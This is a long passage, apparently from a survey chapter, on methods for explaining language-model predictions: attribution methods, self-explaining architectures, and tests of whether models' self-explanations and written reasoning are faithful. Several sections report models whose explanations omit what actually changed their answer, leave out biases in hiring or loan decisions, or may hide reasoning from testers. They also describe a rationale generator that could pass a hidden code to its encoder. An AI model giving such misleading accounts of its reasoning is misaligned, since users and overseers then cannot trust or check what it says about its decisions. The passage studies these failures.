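Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the original text. They recommend measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing this to the user. In the invented example, the linear model accounts for 75% of the weighted variation in the scores. But it predicts −0.03 for "This is", where the classifier gives 0.50, and it doesn't show that "bad" lowers the score when "not" is absent. The figure reaches 75% only because "This is" has a weight of 0.1. If all four copies counted equally, the linear model would predict the scores worse than their plain average does.

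A more direct check is to remove two words separately and then together:

interaction = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

If two words act independently, the result is 0. For "not" and "bad", it is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.80, as large as the score itself. Checking every pair of sentences in a 15-sentence prompt takes 121 queries, which is feasible, but this check can miss interactions among three or more sentences.

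Repetition causes the opposite problem. Suppose two sentences in a prompt state the same deadline, and the model mentions it in the response as long as at least one of them remains. Removing only one doesn't stop the model from mentioning the deadline, so leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of 0. Shapley values give each sentence half the credit, and removing both shows that the response depends on them.

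The second copy of a fact can also be in the model's weights, where no query can delete it. Rezaee and colleagues note that language models can write plausible text from memory after the relevant sentences are removed from the prompt. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and the response repeats it, removing the sentence will probably not change the response. The resulting score of 0 doesn't show whether the model used the sentence.

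## Explaining a prediction from the model's internals

Leave-one-out takes 201 queries for a 200-word review. A researcher with access to the model's weights can score every word with one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates how the output changes with each input number. These scores are attributions, like those from LIME or SHAP, but the methods that produce them are model-specific.

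To use them on the invented classifier, we need a formula for it. Let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b do the same for "bad". Then

f(n, b) = 0.50 − 0.10n − 0.40b + 0.80nb

reproduces all four scores. For "This is not bad", n and b are both 1 and the terms add up to 0.80.

### Gradient times input

The gradient for n is how fast the score changes with n. It equals −0.10 + 0.80b, which is 0.70 when "bad" is present. The gradient for b is −0.40 + 0.80n, which is 0.40 when "not" is present. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. Both inputs are 1, so "not" gets 0.70 and "bad" gets 0.40, the same as with leave-one-out.

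They match because the formula's slope in n is the same from 1 to 0 when b is fixed, so slope times distance gives the true effect of removing the word. If the formula had n² wherever it has n, the classifier would still return the same four scores, since 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, and no method that only queries it could distinguish the two formulas. But the gradient for "not" would double to 1.40.

Gradient times input can make the opposite error, understating a word's effect, where the output levels off. A classifier with the score 1/(1 + e^(−10n)) returns 0.99995 with the word (n = 1) and 0.50 without it (n = 0), so leave-one-out gives the word about 0.50. The curve is nearly flat at n = 1, so gradient times input gives it only 0.0005. Explaining the logit, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability, avoids some of this problem.

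In a real text model, each word enters as an embedding, so the score is a dot product:

score of word t = (embedding of t) · (gradient of the logit for that embedding)

This formula comes from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The formula estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, which may differ from the effect of deleting the word. Some researchers use only the size of the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word raised or lowered it.

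In their 2026 work on interpretable language models, Madsen and colleagues object that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually care what would happen if a word were removed. The gradient gives the same answer as removing the word only if the model is roughly linear over a change that large, and someone with a finished model may have no way to check this.

### Integrated Gradients

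Integrated Gradients takes the curve into account. It starts from a baseline input that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradients along the way. With x for the real input and x′ for the baseline,

score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For the invented classifier, the baseline is "This is", where n and b are both 0, and the path raises them to 1 together. At a point t along the path, the gradient for "not" is −0.10 + 0.80t, which averages 0.30. The gradient for "bad" is −0.40 + 0.80t, which averages 0, and both averages equal the words' Shapley values.

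The two scores add up to 0.30, the difference between the real input's score of 0.80 and the baseline's 0.50. This property, called completeness, holds for any smooth function. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of each input's gradient multiplied by how fast that input is changing. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in the output.

Completeness also helps catch numerical errors, which arise because software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With the sum that Madsen and colleagues give, ten steps produce 0.34 and 0.04 for the invented classifier. These add up to 0.38 rather than 0.30, so ten steps are too few. A hundred steps produce 0.304 and 0.004, which add up to 0.308.

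Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values here because both split the joint effect of 0.80 equally between the two words. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added, and each word is added last, and so receives the joint effect, in one of them. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path, along which both words are added at the same rate. The methods also agree on longer texts if the formula contains only products of different words. For a product of three words, both give each word a third of the effect.

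Shapley values and Integrated Gradients no longer agree when the formula is curved. In the version with n², the Shapley values are still 0.30 and 0, but Integrated Gradients gives 0.43 and −0.13. It gives "bad" a negative score because of how the classifier behaves when "not" is partly present. A sentence either contains "not" or doesn't, so it is debatable whether an explanation should depend on this behavior.

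| What the numbers measure | With queries | With gradients | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the effect of removing one word | leave-one-out | gradient times input | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| the word's share of the difference from "This is" | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0 |

Someone's access to a model therefore doesn't determine which question they want answered. A developer with access to gradients can get either row with less computation, but still has to decide which row to use. The choice of integration path can also change the question being answered. Sequential Integrated Gradients, a variant for text, moves one word at a time and leaves the others in place, and in this example its integrals are 0.70 and 0.40.

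The baseline is the hardest choice. Suppose a researcher uses zeros as the baseline embedding, but the classifier responds to zeros as if each word were half present. The baseline score is then 0.45, and Integrated Gradients gives "not" 0.25 and "bad" 0.10. These scores satisfy completeness, so the check on the total doesn't reveal the problem. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly for this reason. Users choosing a baseline usually have no correct explanation to compare the results with.

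Madsen and colleagues solve the problem by changing the model. Their language model is trained to fill in masked tokens, with the mask appearing in every position, so it learns to treat the mask as missing information. This makes the mask's embedding a natural baseline. They argue that ordinary left-to-right models have no equivalent, because these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as a missing word.

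### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works back from the output, dividing each unit's share of the prediction among the units that fed into it, until it reaches the embeddings. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from amounts that belong to constants in the network. In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

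R(i) = Σⱼ [ z(i, j) / (Σₖ z(k, j) + ε) ] · R(j)

Here z(i, j) is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, and R is relevance. If a unit with a relevance of 1 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, the inputs get shares of 1.5 and −0.5. The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum, keeps the shares from becoming very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

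This rule isn't enough for a transformer. Attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input, so the method needs a rule for dividing a product. Arras and colleagues describe two:

- CP-LRP treats the attention weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the value. It also treats the standard deviation in the normalization layers, which rescale hidden states, as a constant.
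- AttnLRP gives half to the attention weight and half to the value. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the query and key vectors.

The invented classifier also contains a product, 0.80nb. Its other terms give −0.10 to "not" and −0.40 to "bad", and 0.50 stays with the constant. The final scores depend on how we divide the product:

| Rule for the product | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
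| half to each word | 0.30 | 0 |
| all to "bad", with "not" as a constant | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| all to "not", with "bad" as a constant | 0.70 | −0.40 |

Splitting the credit equally gives the Shapley values again. The other two rows correspond to the two orders averaged in the Shapley values, because treating a word as a constant amounts to assuming it was there first. CP-LRP chooses what to treat as constant according to the network's design, so positions that supply values get credit and the queries and keys that set the attention weights get none. Anthropic's attribution graphs make the same simplification, so neither method can explain why a head attended to "not".

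Relevance propagation needs a rule for every type of layer, so it applies to fewer models than a plain gradient method does. However, it has become easier to compute. Arras and colleagues show that you can get the same scores by holding certain quantities constant and running a modified version of gradient times input, without special code for each layer's backward pass.

Arras and colleagues also examine ALTI-Logit, which divides up the logit but stops at the feed-forward parts, so it attributes part of the prediction to those parts instead of to any word. In the earlier evaluations they cite, ALTI-Logit came first in one, LRP in another and AttnLRP in a third. Each evaluation compared a different set of methods, so these results don't establish which is best overall.

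### Where relevance propagation departs from leave-one-out

In a purely linear network, relevance propagation gives exactly the leave-one-out scores. In transformers the two differ, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes.

When a method splits the score of a product equally between its two factors, the scores can depend on the order of multiplication. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If one network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. If another computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The explanations differ even though both networks compute the same function. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, since setting any input to zero makes the output zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each input 8.

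You et al. tested whether attribution methods give equivalent networks the same scores, using two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and no softmax, and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1. Integrated Gradients passed the test with a correlation of 1.00, but its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. A method can therefore be consistent between equivalent networks without measuring what leave-one-out measures.

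The other cause is the softmax. If four tokens all have a score of 0, the softmax still gives each a weight of 0.25, and AttnLRP can pass relevance back through these weights even though there was no evidence from any token. If the scores are large but similar, the weights are also nearly equal, and the local slope is a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed. CP-LRP avoids both problems by not sending relevance through the softmax.

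To measure the effect, You et al. trained BERT to classify short film reviews (SST) and long ones (IMDb). They compared each method with leave-one-out. They also removed words in the order each method ranked them, once starting from the most important and once from the least important. The removal score is the gap between the two results, and a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | IMDb | Removal score, SST | IMDb |
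|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out on short reviews but hardly helped on long ones. Most of the improvement on short reviews came from the middle and later layers.

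You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference, but their removal scores give reason to doubt it for long texts. On IMDb, both versions of relevance propagation did about twice as well as leave-one-out, probably because an enthusiastic review contains many positive words and removing any one of them has little effect. A low correlation with leave-one-out on IMDb is therefore weak evidence against a method.

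The result for Integrated Gradients is harder to defend because its negative removal score on IMDb means that the words it ranked lowest mattered more to the model than those it ranked highest. A poor baseline could have caused this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The experiments cover only BERT and a small digit classifier, so the size of these effects in large language models is unknown.

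### Models that select their reasons

All of these methods divide a finished model's prediction among its inputs, and the result depends on the rule for dividing it. Another option is to build a model that predicts only from words it has selected. Lei and colleagues did this in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Their system has two networks. The generator reads the text and selects some of its words, the rationale, and the encoder predicts the label from the rationale alone. Training minimises the average, over training texts and over rationales z that the generator might select, of

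‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where y is the correct answer and zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if not. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the number of selected words, and the third penalizes every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Suppose the correct answer for "This is not bad" is 1, λ₁ is 0.02 and λ₂ is 0.01. If the encoder gives selected words the same scores as the invented classifier, the totals are:

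| Selected words | Error | Length | Switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 |
| not bad | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| not | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| none | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best rationale is "not bad", which keeps the two words together, whereas a list of scores would separate them. But with λ₁ at 0.20, "not bad" would have a loss of 0.45, which is higher than the loss for selecting nothing. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a version of the penalty that keeps the share of selected words close to a chosen level, which discourages selecting too few words as well as too many.

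Nobody has to label the rationales, but training is awkward because selecting a word is a yes-or-no decision, which has no gradient. Lei and colleagues sampled rationales and estimated the gradient with a reinforcement-learning method. According to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), Bastings and colleagues later got better estimates by reformulating the sampling step.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) concludes that the extracts are generally concise and can sufficiently explain the predictions. The encoder can't use a word it never receives, but the generator has read the whole text, and the objective allows it to pass the encoder a code. For example, it could select "is" in every positive review and "This" in every negative one. If the encoder learned this code, its error would be close to 0, and the total for "This is not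 bad" would be about 0.04, lower than for the genuine rationale. Comparing rationales with human annotations, as Lei and colleagues did, would expose such a crude code but might miss a subtler one.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *B-cos LM*, that because the generator and the encoder are both neural networks, it remains unclear how the generator chooses the words and how the encoder uses them. A rationale shows which words were available to the encoder, but a researcher would still have to examine the encoder to find out whether "not" reversed the meaning of "bad".

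Lei and colleagues point out that the encoder could be a convolutional network, a network that averages word vectors or even a boosting classifier. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* still classifies rationale methods as not model-agnostic, because they require specific architectures and training procedures.

### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues convert an existing language model into one whose attributions come directly from its own calculations. They remove all the constants that the network adds (its biases) and replace every weighted sum with

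B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction. Setting B to 1 gives an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B suppresses inputs that match the weights poorly. Take two inputs of length 1 with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3. At B = 1, the first produces three times the output of the second, and at B = 1.5, the setting in the main experiments, 5.2 times. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

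For a given text, the whole network then reduces to a single multiplication, W(x)x. Multiplying each word's embedding by its part of W(x) gives the word's score, and the scores add up exactly to the logit. The scores don't show the effect of deleting a word, because deleting it would also change W(x). There is also more than one way to divide a joint effect, even when the sum is exact, because 0.80nb can be read as either "0.80b times n" or "0.80n times b".

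The main comparison used BERT on news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDb) and hate speech (HateXplain). Wang and colleagues masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The scores below give that drop in points, averaged over masking from 10% to 90% of the words.

| Explanation | Model | AG News | IMDb | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
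| attention | ordinary BERT | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | ordinary BERT | 27.0 | 29.3 | 37.3 |
| LIME | ordinary BERT | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
| Shapley values, sampled | ordinary BERT | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DecompX, which divides up the prediction inside the network | ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| LIME | B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| B-cos | B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

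B-cos explanations beat the best method on ordinary BERT by 14.6 points on average. Part of this advantage probably comes from the B-cos model relying on fewer words, so that masking them has a larger effect. LIME also scores 13 to 19 points higher on the B-cos model than on ordinary BERT. It is fairer to compare both methods on the B-cos model, where its own explanations beat LIME by 5 to 6 points on news and film reviews and by 19 on hate speech.

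Another test joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the passage from that class. B-cos did best on two datasets, but on IMDb, sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher (71.3% to 70.3%). Five people also rated explanations of 50 predictions. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than those from three other methods.

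The explanations need very little computation. LIME took 85 times as long on ordinary BERT, and sampled Shapley values took 465 times as long. Converting the model lowered accuracy by about one point on news and hate speech, and from 94.1% to 89.9% on IMDb. Further pre-training of the converted model before fine-tuning recovered almost half of the IMDb drop.

A model that is easier to explain can also be more biased. People labelled 49% of the test texts containing the word "black" as hateful. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them as hateful, while B-cos BERT labelled 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. The explanations make such a bias easier to notice, but a developer still has to look for it. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers built on BERT and similar models, and did not compare B-cos with other self-explaining designs.

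### Language models with interpretable parts

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey other designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if changing its readable parts directly changes the output. They sort designs into five families, according to whether developers make the mathematics readable, tie internal variables to concepts, separate the representation into independent parts, divide the network into modules, or keep most connections or activations at zero.

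In the most readable design, the generalized additive model, the output is the sum of a constant and one function for each input. An extended version adds a function for each pair of inputs. The formula for the invented classifier has this extended form, and its 0.80 for "not" and "bad" together is a joint effect that a list of word scores leaves out. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and language also depends on larger combinations and word order.

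As a compromise, Backpack language models give each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict from a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on context. A person can inspect the senses of "bad" and see how much each one contributed. But the weights can't be negative, so "not" can reduce the weight of a negative sense of "bad" but can't reverse the sign of its contribution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that adding up fixed senses may be too restrictive when senses interact.

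They also report that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. For instance, transformers whose weights are mostly zero contain compact circuits that people can follow, but they run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale.

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs, is an attempt at a larger scale. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Between the transformer and the final prediction, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

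h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, which come from a library of more than 33,000 that an automatic system used to label the training text. The second, u, is a similar sum for unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels from the library. The third, ε, is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the logit for a word is the sum of the three parts' contributions. If a concept is active at 0.9 and its vector would add 2 to the logit at full strength, it contributes 1.8. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each logit.

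This sum is exact only because ε is whatever the concepts leave over, so even random concepts would give an exact sum. The explanation's value depends on how much of the prediction goes through the concepts and whether their names are right. In Steerling-8B, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the logit's size, but the unknown concepts have no names, so named concepts account for less. A language model that compared the names of known concepts with the words they promote rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

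The concepts also explain only the last step. For "This is not bad", they might show that a concept such as mild praise raised the probability of the next word, but not how the transformer got from "not" and "bad" to mild praise. Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, with the mask as a baseline, to explain the effect of input words. They say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

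Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged from 48.2% (LLaMA 2) to 67.3% (OLMo 2), with a mean of about 58%. Those six were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Most of them also date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the leading models of 2026.

Madsen and colleagues got a better estimate by training smaller models with and without the concept module. Over a thousandfold range of compute, they found a small, fixed difference in how performance scaled, with no growing penalty. The comparison is difficult for the smallest models because the module makes up 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. They also found that interpretability improved with scale, although the concepts' share of the prediction in Steerling-8B was lower than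 the 91.5% they had extrapolated from smaller models.

### The cost of retraining

El Zini and Awad worried in 2022 that interpretable architectures would require retraining and might not perform as well. The later work considerably weakens the objection about retraining for classifiers. A developer who adapts BERT to a task has to fine-tune it anyway, and on IMDb the B-cos version reached its best validation result in about 3,700 training steps, compared with 7,300 for ordinary BERT.

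For a general language model, the cost is still high. Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and also required labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts. A company that is about to train a new model would use most of that compute anyway, so the extra cost may be acceptable. But El Zini and Awad's argument holds for a company that already has a good model.

Their concern about performance is better supported. B-cos BERT loses four points on film reviews, and no experiment has shown how much a concept module would reduce performance at the size of the leading commercial models. Madsen and colleagues' scaling results suggest that the loss might stay small, but the step from 8 billion parameters to those models is large.

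Retraining also replaces the model that needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Suppose a bank's existing classifier rejected a customer. An interpretable replacement would only let the bank explain the replacement's own decision about that customer, which may rely on different words or even be an approval. The bank still needs a post-hoc method to explain the original rejection.

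## Explanations the three levels do not place, and other ways of sorting

If the bank's classifier were a language model, an employee could ask it why it had rejected the customer. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation. Getting one takes a single query and only text access to the model, and the reply can be about any part of it. A chatbot that calls "This is not bad" positive may explain that "not" reverses "bad", which is an output-level explanation. It may answer just as fluently if the user asks what its embedding of "bad" encodes, or which layer combines the two words.

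Self-explanations therefore appear to fill the empty cells in El Zini and Awad's grid, which are for model-agnostic explanations of embeddings and hidden states. But a user with only text access cannot check a model's claims about its layers against its hidden states.

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum and the component that explains it the explanator. With LIME, the explanandum is the black box and the explanator is a small linear model, whose fit anyone can measure. Self-explanation is unusual because the same network is both. That network learned to write from human text, so it can produce the reasons a person would give, whether or not those reasons led to its output.

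### When an added word changes the answer

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. A researcher adds a word to the text and runs the model again. If the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the added word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran tests of this kind on 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, the largest Qwen2.5 model had to decide whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being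 outdoors. This explanation gives no hint that the building's colour affected the answer.

A model can get a perfect score on the original test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. In 2024, Siegel and the same three co-authors therefore proposed measuring the correlation between how much a word matters and whether the explanation mentions it. The invented figures below show how the two measures can give different results. They assume that a researcher adds 1,000 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer.

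| Explanations | Mention of the 20 words that matter | Mention of the other 980 | Original test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 10 | 49 | 50% | 0.27 |
| long | 18 | 490 | 90% | 0.11 |
| the whole input, repeated | 20 | 980 | 100% | undefined |

The correlation favours short explanations because so few of the added words matter. This imbalance is realistic, since on one of the three datasets only 1.4% of the added words changed Qwen's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths. They plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant words mentioned, and use the area under the curve as the score. A score of 0.5 means mentions are unrelated to importance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the short and long explanations together give 0.80.

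Within each model family, larger models scored higher. This is encouraging, but the tasks were common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people like to hear. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not extend to cases where the real reasons are unwelcome. They also describe work on hiring, loans and university admissions in which eight leading models had biases, some about gender, race and religion, that their explanations left out.

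In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) raise a further objection to the test. Adding a word may also make the model rely on a different part of the text, so the word may not be the only cause of the new answer. For example, "greyish" may have led Qwen to give "sweeping the ground" more weight, in which case Qwen's explanation was incomplete rather than false. Either way, the omission of "greyish" is serious for someone who wants to know what would change the answer.

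### Predicting the model's next answer

The counterfactual test can catch a bad explanation, but it doesn't measure how much a good one is worth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their experiment works as follows:

1. A model receives a short profile, for example of a patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
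2. The researchers pick a second profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both profiles and the first answer, and predicts the first model's answer for the second profile.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation in view.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

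gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

The experiment covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Averaged over models, the gain was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

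Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, including one that has nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
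| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In all five families, the models' own explanations were better than those from another family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The table supports this, but it also shows that this knowledge adds little. Explanations from another family keep 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit probably comes from spelling out criteria that capable models share. This may not matter to a user who only wants to predict the model. But as evidence about what the model computed, the difference of 2 to 4 points is more relevant than the overall gain of up to 36.5%.

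For 5.8% to 15.1% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly inconsistent here.

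On the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the two profiles differed in sex, race or age, so models did not generally seem to be concealing their biases. Misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation differed, which suggests that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. Random variation in the models' answers also accounts for some of the errors. Even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of only 77.8%, still far above the 35.6% achieved with the model's explanations.

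### Comparing explanations with hidden states

Good predictions don't show that an explanation describes the model's computation. Bhan and colleagues test whether it does more directly, by looking for the explanation's content in the hidden states.

One of their tasks uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. A model that answers "Sweden" might explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. The researchers use a second language model to extract "Ingmar Bergman" from the explanation. They then translate hidden states from the early part of the computation into words, and call the explanation faithful if Bergman appears in at least one translation.

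For classification, they test an explanation by intervening on the model's hidden states. They compute a direction for each concept, such as "business", from a difference between average hidden states, as some of the newer probes do. They then remove this direction from the hidden states in increasing amounts and measure the effect on the probability of the model's answer. The explanation's score is the share of the concepts it mentions whose removal affects that probability.

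For correct answers, the results were:

| Model | Two-step questions | News topics | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Larger Gemma models gave more faithful explanations on the two-step questions but not on the other tasks, so the steady improvement with size that Siegel and colleagues found may depend on the task or the test.

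The first column needs particular care because, as with a probe, the translation may include a name the model didn't use or miss one it did. Still, when the models answered correctly, the right intermediate name appeared only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes go straight from the film to the country, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The explanation about Bergman would then be a good argument for the answer, but it wouldn't describe how the model reached it.

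Two years earlier, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared self-explanations with attributions in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. They had three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters classify excerpts from film reviews and then name the phrases that had influenced them most. These phrases partly matched those people had marked as important, but did not correlate with scores from gradients or attention. On titles of food recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" usually determine the class, the self-explanations did correlate with gradient times input.

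Randl and colleagues argue that the models mostly imitate human judgement, and another of their results fits this view. When they masked words in order of importance, the human markings predicted changes in the film classifications about as well as the best self-explanations did. The people who made those markings knew nothing about the models, so an explanation can do well on this test without any self-knowledge.

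They also asked each model to rewrite the text, with as few changes as possible, so that the model's own answer would be different. One reviewer wrote that the film hints at being great fun, then added "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 changed the ending to "And indeed, these are more than just hints." This kind of self-explanation is much easier to check, because anyone can send the rewrite to the model as a new query and see whether its answer changes.

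On film reviews, the rewrites changed the answer 95% of the time for Gemma 7B and 94% for Llama 3, but only 39% for Gemma 2B. On food recalls, the best rate was 41%. Llama 3 often replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the correct answer stayed the same. Randl and colleagues think that naming the class to switch to would help. A failed rewrite still does little harm, because the user can detect it with one more query. A user with only text access cannot check the claim that "Alas" was the most important word as easily.

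### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they compute the answer partly from those steps. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text describes how the model decided. Reasoning written before the answer can be faithful in both senses, but an explanation that a user asks for afterwards can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

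A reasoning text can affect the answer without including everything that influenced it. Suppose a user mentions that a friend liked the film, and this inclines the model towards "positive". The model then writes that "not" reverses "bad", and answers "positive". If deleting the sentence about "not" changes the answer, the reasoning had an effect, but it still leaves out the influence of the friend's opinion.

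Researchers have often tested for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Mayne and colleagues, this test is becoming less informative because hints are less likely to influence newer models. If a model ignores the hint, it has no influence to disclose. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful.

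Because the prediction experiment doesn't depend on tricking the model, Mayne and colleagues could also use it to test reasoning. They reached the same overall conclusion when predictors saw a model's reasoning instead of the explanation written for the user. Longer reasoning made models' explanations only slightly more useful, if at all. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, also explained themselves better than other models could explain them. The small advantage of self-explanations therefore can't come entirely from rereading earlier reasoning.

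These results concern models with no obvious incentive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to disguise its reasoning, and they occasionally saw signs that models knew they were being tested. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the experiment on a commercial model, because some providers encrypt the reasoning or return only a summary. A summary doesn't correct unfaithful reasoning and may also misrepresent it.

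### Explaining a prediction by its training data

A prediction also has causes outside the trained model. The hypothetical classifier may have learned from a handful of training reviews to treat "not bad" as praise. Listing those reviews answers the output-level question of why the model gave this score, but the reviews aren't in the sentence, the embeddings or the hidden states.

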